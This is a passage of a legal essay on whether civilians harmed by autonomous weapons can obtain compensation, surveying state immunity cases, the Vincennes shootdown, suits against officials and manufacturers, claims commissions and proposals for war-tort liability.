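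This understanding leaves customary law to decide whether A is immune. The leading authority on that law is the International Court of Justice's 2012 judgment in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (*Germany v. Italy*).

The claims came from the German occupation of Italy between 1943 and 1945. Some concerned the 203 civilians whom the Hermann Göring division killed around Civitella in one day in June 1944, in reprisal for the deaths of four German soldiers. Others came from civilians such as Luigi Ferrini, whom the Germans deported to forced labour, and from captured Italian soldiers to whom Germany refused prisoner-of-war status and protections. Germany admitted that all of this was unlawful, but when Italian courts let the victims sue, it took Italy to the ICJ. The court ruled by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity.

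Italy first relied on the territorial tort exception, because some of the crimes had taken place on its soil. The ICJ noted that the exception had originated in cases about traffic accidents and other insurable risks. Nine of the ten national immunity statutes it considered contained the exception. Seven of those nine had no general exclusion for foreign armed forces, but no court in those seven countries had had to apply the exception to an armed conflict. Courts in other countries, including France, Poland and Slovenia, had nearly always held Germany immune from claims over acts of war. In the Polish case, German forces had burned the claimant's village in 1944 and murdered several hundred people. Greece's Supreme Court had denied Germany immunity in 2000 in a case over the Distomo massacre, but a Greek special court rejected its reasoning two years later.

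The judges concluded that customary international law still requires immunity for what a state's armed forces do on another state's territory "in the course of conducting an armed conflict". If A and B were at war, that immunity covers the attack on the daughter's village, whether a machine or a platoon carried it out.

Italy's second argument was that a state loses immunity by committing crimes this serious. The ICJ saw a logical problem with this, because immunity protects a state from trial as well as judgment, so a court has to rule on it before hearing the evidence. If immunity depended on whether the state had committed a war crime, the court would have to hold a trial to decide whether it could hold one. If an accusation were enough, claimants could avoid immunity by the way they drafted their claims. Courts in Canada, Britain, New Zealand and several other countries had refused to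 make such an exception.

The judges also rejected the argument that immunity must give way because the ban on murdering civilians is a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), which prevails over any conflicting rule. They found no conflict, because immunity determines which courts may hear a claim and doesn't affect whether the state's conduct was lawful, so an immune state can still owe reparation.

Finally, Italy argued that its courts were the victims' last resort. Germany had refused to compensate the captured soldiers on the ground that prisoners of war have no claim to pay for forced labour, though it had denied them prisoner-of-war status at the time. The ICJ expressed "surprise — and regret" at this refusal and accepted that immunity might leave these people without any judicial remedy. But it found nothing in state practice that makes immunity depend on the victim having another remedy.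 It also thought such a condition unworkable, since after most wars governments settle claims between themselves for a lump sum. It suggested that Germany and Italy negotiate.

This last point is the most useful part of the judgment for writers who say that victims of autonomous weapons would have no remedy. The judges upheld immunity even against people whose injuries were admitted and who perhaps had no other court to turn to.

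The three dissenters gave different reasons. Giorgio Gaja, the judge whom Italy had appointed for the case, thought state practice on the tort exception varied so much that, in some cases, a state could either grant or refuse immunity without breaking the law. Abdulqawi Yusuf argued that immunity should give way when the crimes are grave and the victims have no other means of redress. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade denied that massacre and deportation to slave labour are sovereign acts, and put the victims' right of access to justice first.

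Gaja's objection is the hardest to answer, because every decision the majority found on acts of war concerned the Second World War, and nearly all had the same defendant, a state that had made extensive post-war settlements. Those decisions are a narrow basis for a worldwide rule about every later war. Yusuf's argument also has more force in this case than the majority allowed, because Germany had admitted its wrongdoing and there was little left to try. His argument would be harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because the parties would dispute what the weapon did and why.

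### Strikes outside a war

The ICJ declined to decide whether the tort exception applies to sovereign acts in general, so its judgment does not stop B's courts from hearing a claim by the family of an exile whom A's intelligence service killed in B in peacetime. The trend since then favours the family. The UK Supreme Court listed newer statutes in Russia, Spain, Hungary and China whose tort exceptions do not distinguish between sovereign and commercial acts. China, whose statute dates from 2024, had criticised the draft of Article 12 in 1990 for not making that distinction.

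A peacetime strike by A's air force is a harder case. The ICJ reviewed national rulings on damage by visiting warships and on military exercises, along with an Irish case about a foreign soldier who had crossed the border without permission. It said that these rulings "suggest" immunity for the sovereign acts of armed forces generally. The holding itself may also cover such a strike, because many international lawyers think that any use of armed force by one state against another begins an armed conflict, however brief. The holding extends to other state bodies working with the armed forces, so an intelligence service that borrows the air force's drones may share its immunity.

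The judgment clearly does not cover violence by police, border guards or spies acting on their own. This gap is real, but it would affect few of the civilians discussed in the debate over autonomous weapons, since the usual example there is a battlefield.

### Courts that refuse immunity

In 2012 the ICJ could rely on an "almost complete absence of contrary jurisprudence". Courts in several countries have since ruled the other way.

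In judgment 238 of October 2014, Italy's Constitutional Court held that the Italian constitution guarantees judicial protection of fundamental rights, and that a customary rule denying this to victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity cannot enter Italian law. The court did not dispute the ICJ's account of customary international law. After the judgment, claimants had brought more than 25 new cases by 2022, by Germany's count, according to Dawn's *Germany takes Italy to UN court again over Nazi compensation claims* (2022), and in two of them Italian courts were trying to seize German state property in Rome. Germany went back to the ICJ on 29 April 2022, as EAPIL's *Jurisdictional Immunities* (2022) recounts.

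Italy then set up its own fund to pay successful claimants and barred them from enforcing their judgments against German property. The Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in July 2023. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with Love*, this resolved the enforcement parts of Germany's new case, but not the question of whether Italy may allow such suits at all.

In January 2021 South Korea's Seoul Central District Court refused Japan immunity in a suit over women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery, and awarded twelve claimants 100 million won each. Three months later another bench of the same court upheld Japan's immunity in a similar case. The Seoul High Court overturned the second ruling in November 2023, reasoning that customary international law no longer protects a state that commits torts against people in the country where they sue. Brazil's highest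 court also refused Germany immunity in 2021, over a fishing boat that a German submarine had sunk in Brazilian waters. The ICJ had cited an earlier Brazilian judgment about such a sinking as support for immunity.

The Ukrainian cases are the closest to modern weapons because they concern a war that was still going on. In April 2022 Ukraine's Supreme Court allowed the family of a man killed in the east of the country in 2014 to sue Russia. The court relied on the tort exception, and also reasoned that a state that invades another in breach of the UN Charter cannot invoke the equality of states to avoid answering for it. A Ukrainian family whose relatives die in an attack by a Russian autonomous drone can presumably sue at home on the same basis. Collecting damages is harder than winning the case, since Russia does not pay and its assets abroad are separately immune from enforcement.

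Not all of these rulings would help the victim of a malfunction. The Italian exception covers war crimes and crimes against humanity, so a civil claimant could face the same difficulty that Human Rights Watch found in criminal law, the lack of a guilty mind. The Seoul and Kyiv rulings depend far more on where the harm took place, so a claimant in those courts could more easily sue over a software error.

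These courts have not yet changed international law either. In *Shehabi*, the UK Supreme Court quoted Lord Bingham's warning, from an earlier case about torture, that "one swallow does not make a rule of international law". There are now several such decisions, but two of the countries have strong grievances against the defendant, and the Italian judges accepted that they were departing from the international rule.

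In *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs* (2019), the tort scholar Haim Abraham makes a more general case against immunity for wartime torts. He argues that war does not suspend the ordinary duty to repair wrongful losses. Civilian losses may be justified if the attack that caused them complied with the laws of war. But in his view, a state that violates those laws wrongs the people it injures, much as a careless driver does, and owes compensation to them personally, not just a lump sum to their government that could be spent on roads.

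The ICJ would answer that judges cannot tell which attacks were lawful without holding the trial that immunity forbids. That is a good objection to an exception for war crimes but a poor one to a territorial exception, because B's court can decide at the outset that the village is in B and leave the lawfulness of the attack for the trial. Abraham's approach also suits autonomous weapons fairly well, because it depends on whether the attack was wrongful, not on whether an officer deserves punishment.

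### A third country

If the daughter now lives in country C, the territorial tort exception does not help her, because her parents did not die there. In *Kazemi Estate v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Canadian version applies only if the acts that caused the injury took place in Canada, and that continued suffering after the victim or the family comes home is not enough. A challenge based on the right of access to a court also failed, by nine votes to eight, in *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001). The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could grant Kuwait immunity from a claim over alleged torture in Kuwait without violating that right.

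That leaves exceptions for terrorism, which only the United States and Canada have enacted, according to Just Security's *Iran’s ICJ Case Against Canada Tests the Terrorism Exception to Sovereign Immunity*. Canada has applied its exception to Iran and Syria. The best-known case began in January 2020, a few hours after the missile attack on al-Asad, when Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran. Iran said that an operator had mistaken it for a hostile target. JURIST's *Iran challenges Canada’s jurisdiction in alleged terrorism civil cases at ICJ* (2023) reports that an Ontario court found the downing was an act of terrorism, which allowed the families to seek compensation. Iran did not defend the suit, so nobody tested its account of a mistake in court. A government that blamed its targeting software would have a better chance of defeating the claim if it defended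 the suit.

In June 2023 Iran took Canada to the ICJ, arguing that Canada's terrorism exception violates customary law. The argument has some support in the 2012 judgment, where the ICJ remarked that the American exception had "no counterpart in the legislation of other States". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Why Canada’s Terrorism Exception Does Not Violate International Law* defends Canada's exception.

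Daniel Franchini, an international lawyer, has argued that some of the American exceptions are defensible only as countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take against a state that has wronged it, to bring that state back into compliance. It must be proportionate and must stop when the wrongdoer complies. If Franchini is right, suits under these exceptions are more a tool of foreign policy than a right of the victims, and a government should end them once its dispute with the other state is over.

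The argument also limits which countries can copy the American approach. A country whose own citizens died in an unlawful strike may be able to claim that the attacker wronged it. Country C would struggle to make that claim, because A attacked B, and the daughter was not C's citizen when her parents died.

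## If the foreign state cannot be sued, what remedies are left?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had just been firing at Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the case because the *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them.

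The incident is an imperfect precedent because Aegis was running in a semi-automatic mode and the captain decided to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while sailors under stress reported that it was descending. But the aftermath is unusually instructive because the families sued both the government and the weapon makers, and Iran brought its own claim.

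The families' case reached the Ninth Circuit as *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The defendants first argued that the dispute was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Judge Stephen Reinhardt disagreed. He noted that the Supreme Court had made the Navy return two fishing boats it seized during the Spanish-American War, and he thought a suit for damages interfered less with the military than an order to change its conduct would. Other judges have been more cautious. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two Yemeni men killed by an American drone sought a declaration that the strike was unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit refused to hear the case on political-question grounds.

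The families in *Koohi* lost anyway, because of the combatant activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that "time of war" includes any significant armed conflict. He also held that the exception depends on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance". The exception would have protected the government even if the crew had shot down the airliner on purpose, and he added that it did not matter whether a missile was "smart" or dumb. The families' second statute, the Public Vessels Act, has no express exception for combat, but he read one into it.

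On this reasoning, a weapon's autonomy is irrelevant. But Reinhardt's reasons for the exception fit autonomous weapons less well. He thought Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions in battle. An engineer who sets a target-recognition threshold in an office two years earlier is under no such pressure, and tort law is supposed to make people in that position more careful. Reinhardt's other main reason applies better. He saw little sense in compensating only the few people injured by negligence when war hurts countless innocent people.

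Iran had meanwhile taken the United States to the International Court of Justice in May 1989, alleging breaches of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation and other treaties. It relied on clauses in aviation treaties that refer disputes to the court. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996 before the court ruled.

Under the *Settlement Agreement* that Iran and the United States filed with the court, the United States paid $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. American officials said that families would receive $300,000 for a wage earner and $150,000 for anyone else, which fits the total if 164 of the victims were wage earners. According to Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, the governments apparently never published the annexes listing the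 names and the terms of distribution. The agreement records that the United States had expressed "deep regret". It contains no admission or denial of liability, and it bars anyone from treating it as a precedent.

Foreigners also died on the flight. In *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989), the US Department of Justice advised that the government could pay settlements with the victims' countries from a standing fund.

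The Iranian families received money only because their government took up the claim and could find treaties that arguably gave the ICJ jurisdiction. Those treaties protect airliners, so they would not help the daughter in Crootof's example, whose parents died in their village.

### Suing the officials

The daughter could try suing the general who sent the weapon. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) that the FSIA covers states and leaves the immunity of individual officials to the common law. Judges normally give considerable weight to the State Department's views on that immunity.

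*Matar v. Dichter* (2009) arose from a July 2002 airstrike in which an Israeli jet dropped a one-ton bomb on an apartment building in Gaza City, killing Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and 14 other people. Survivors and relatives sued Avi Dichter, the former head of Israel's security agency, while he was visiting the United States. The State Department urged the court to recognise his immunity. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, did so, reasoning that a former official keeps immunity for what he did in office.

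Ismail Ziada, a Dutch-Palestinian, also failed in the Netherlands. An Israeli airstrike on his family's home in Gaza in July 2014 killed his mother, three brothers, a sister-in-law, a nephew and a visitor. He sued Benny Gantz, then Israel's chief of staff, and Amir Eshel, then commander of its air force, and argued that he could not get a fair hearing in Israel. He also pointed out that officials accused of war crimes cannot always rely on immunity for official acts in a criminal court. The Dutch courts replied that a criminal trial concerns the defendant's own guilt, whereas a civil judgment against the two men would in effect judge Israel's conduct. The Dutch Supreme Court ended the case in August 2023.

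Both men were immune because they had acted for the state, and neither ruling depended on the type of weapon. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon also acts for the state. Even if a legislature removed this immunity, the daughter might gain little. The general's best defence would be that he could not have foreseen the machine's mistake, and that defence gets stronger as the machine becomes more autonomous.

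### Suing the manufacturer

In *Koohi*, Reinhardt accepted that the companies behind Aegis had no sovereign immunity, since they were private. He still dismissed the claims against them as preempted, meaning that federal law displaced the law under which the families sued. In his view, neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people the military directs force against in combat.

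The Supreme Court had set out the main test for military equipment four years earlier, in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

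Lower courts then extended the idea to almost anything that contractors did in a war zone. The Supreme Court rejected this extension in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). A Taliban operative employed under a military contract had built a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was badly injured when he confronted the man. The Army blamed Fluor, the contractor, for failing to supervise the operative. The Court voted six to three to let Hencely's suit proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff complains of.

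*Boyle* gives the example of a government that orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer remains liable for leaving out a safety feature, because it could have included one and still fulfilled the contract. Much of the software in an autonomous weapon looks more like the air conditioner than the helicopter escape hatch at issue in *Boyle*. A ministry may specify how reliably the weapon must recognise tanks and leave the training data to the company. If the weapon attacks a farmer because the data contained too few tractors, the government did not choose that flaw.

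*Hencely* does not settle the daughter's case. Thomas did not mention *Koohi*, and he assumed without deciding that the government's interest in combat decisions can sometimes preempt such claims. A manufacturer could argue that the military decided to deploy the weapon, and that Hencely was an American soldier suing over a contractor's disobedience, not someone attacked by an American weapon. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such trials would draw juries into judging military strategy. Still, the account of contractor protection in Human Rights Watch's two reports, which predate the ruling, now looks too pessimistic. A claimant who can show that the software departed from the specifications, or that the specifications did not cover the flaw, has a much better argument than before. She would still have to prove the defect, which is harder when the weapon is autonomous.

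Two months later, the Supreme Court narrowed another American route, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for certain violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the company had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them for their religion. The Court held that federal judges may not create new causes of action under the statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), an article on a Harvard Law School forum, concludes that the ruling largely ended a serious litigation risk for multinational companies. The daughter could therefore hardly sue an American manufacturer for complicity in A's war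 crime. *Cisco* does not bar an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product, which depends on other law.

A private foreign manufacturer cannot claim its government customer's immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, tried to claim it when WhatsApp sued the company for hacking users' phones. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that the FSIA determines which entities have foreign state immunity, and that a private company doing a government's work is not one of them. A company that a foreign government owns directly can claim immunity because the FSIA treats it as part of the state, but the exception for commercial activity also applies to it.

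### Claims between states

The underlying obligation remains even when a state is immune from suit. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the 2022 report of the UN expert group on these weapons, which agreed that every internationally wrongful act by a state involving them "entails international responsibility of that State". A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. With an autonomous weapon, the relevant conduct includes the commander's decision to use it, so A cannot avoid responsibility for the attack on the village by blaming the software.

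Magdalena Pacholska makes this argument in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023). She finds that the remaining difficulties come from older uncertainties in the laws of war, especially about honest mistakes, and are not unique to artificial intelligence. Lawyers disagree, as they would have in 1988, about whether a state breaks the rule against attacking civilians when its forces attack people they reasonably mistook for fighters. For hypothetical weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond any set limit, she suggests treating the machine as if it were an organ of the state, like a soldier.

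Human Rights Watch would still object that a payment from A's treasury punishes no commander. That was also true of the *Vincennes*, and the objection is to the purpose of state responsibility. Pacholska and McDougall, who agree that autonomy creates no special gap here, have the stronger legal argument. But their conclusion doesn't help the daughter much unless somebody enforces the obligation.

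The claim usually belongs to B, whose government may decide not to bring it, perhaps because B depends on A for trade or protection. B may also give up the claim as part of a peace settlement. International law does not clearly oblige B to give the victims any money it receives. If B wants to sue, it needs a court whose jurisdiction A has accepted.

Regional human rights courts are the main exception, because individuals can bring cases in them and member states cannot plead foreign state immunity. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The judges thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and found that Russia had taken no measures to make sure the target was correctly identified. They did not need to establish who had fired it. That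 approach would suit cases about autonomous weapons well, because it depends more on the state's precautions than on any one person's state of mind. But Russia had left the European human rights system in 2022, and few of the countries where people expect autonomous weapons to be used belong to such a court.

### Payments without a lawsuit

Armies sometimes pay victims voluntarily. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed at least 42 people. The United States offered $6,000 for each death, roughly a fortieth of the average payment for Flight 655. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments to civilians harmed by American forces. The advantage of these payments is that nobody has to show why the weapon hit the wrong building. However, they come without admission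 of liability, and a family that receives nothing has no right to appeal.

A claims commission gives victims something closer to a right to compensation. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for all direct losses from the invasion and set up a commission that paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, mostly out of Iraqi oil revenue. Because the invasion was unlawful, claimants did not have to prove that each attack broke the laws of war. Many families who had lost a relative could claim a fixed $2,500 with simple documents. This design would remove most of the difficulties that autonomy creates, because a family would need to prove the death and its connection to the invasion, but not a defect in the weapon.

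Ukraine and its allies are trying to set up a similar body. The *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, a Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. The commission would decide claims that people, companies and the state file with a Register of Damage, which has recorded losses since 2023. Claims could cover damage anywhere in Ukraine's recognised territory, including its airspace and waters. A Ukrainian whose house a Russian drone destroyed could therefore seek an award without suing Russia in a national court.

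The commission does not yet exist. The treaty needs 25 ratifications, and the American Society of International Law says the ratifying states must also meet a 50 per cent threshold tied to the Register. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) counted ten ratifications on 1 October 2026, and about ten more countries had told Ukraine they would ratify soon. The German parliament approved the treaty later that month, Ukrinform reported. Funding is a bigger problem, because the treaty only anticipates a possible compensation fund and Russia has agreed to none of this. Kuwait's claimants were paid because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council could take a share of Iraq's oil income, but Russia has a veto in the Council.

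### War torts and no-fault compensation

Crootof's proposal would create a standing obligation before the next war. In her 2016 article, a state would be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war that its autonomous weapons commit, so the daughter would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A second article, also called *War Torts* (2022), extends the proposal to all weapons and to civilian harm in armed conflict even when the attack was lawful. By then Crootof thought the larger gap was in the law of war itself, which gives individual civilians no remedy for lawful or accidental harm. An international tribunal or claims commission could hear the cases, or states could waive their immunity in national courts.

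The 2022 version is fairer to victims, because a lawful strike leaves them just as bereaved as an unlawful one. It also avoids much of the argument about what the machine did and why. Under the 2016 version, even with strict liability, the daughter must still show a serious violation, which is difficult because an unexplained attack by a machine may look like a tragic but lawful error.

Strict liability could also make armies more careful. A ministry that pays for every civilian death has a reason to test its software and to keep unreliable weapons out of villages. The effect depends on the amount, however, and a rich country would hardly notice paying $6,000 a death.

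A no-fault scheme would pay victims on proof of harm alone. Human Rights Watch compares it with the American programme for people injured by vaccines. The organisation thinks that few governments would agree to set one up, and that such schemes make more sense for products that benefit the public, like vaccines, than for weapons.

Its remaining objection, and the most serious, is that compensation alone assigns no blame, but this only shows that a compensation scheme should not replace prosecutions. A government can pay the daughter this year and still investigate its officers. Requiring the military to publish the cause of each incident would also give her some of the recognition that money does not. The comparison with vaccines is not a reason to refuse her payment either, since villagers get no benefit from the weapon and have, if anything, a stronger claim than patients who agreed to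 an injection. Reluctant governments would also have to consent to a binding ban, which would probably require them to give up more than a compensation fund would.

The UN talks suggest that consent is hard to get. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others stopped the convention's review conference in November 2026 from authorising treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

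The group's draft includes a part on accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft's principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft also refers to a chain of human command and control, and the coalition emphasised that such chains must always be human. These provisions address who must answer for an attack, which is useful against a government that blames its software. They do not by themselves give victims a court to sue in or compensation. The conference adopted no binding rules, so it created no new right to reparation and left state immunity unchanged.
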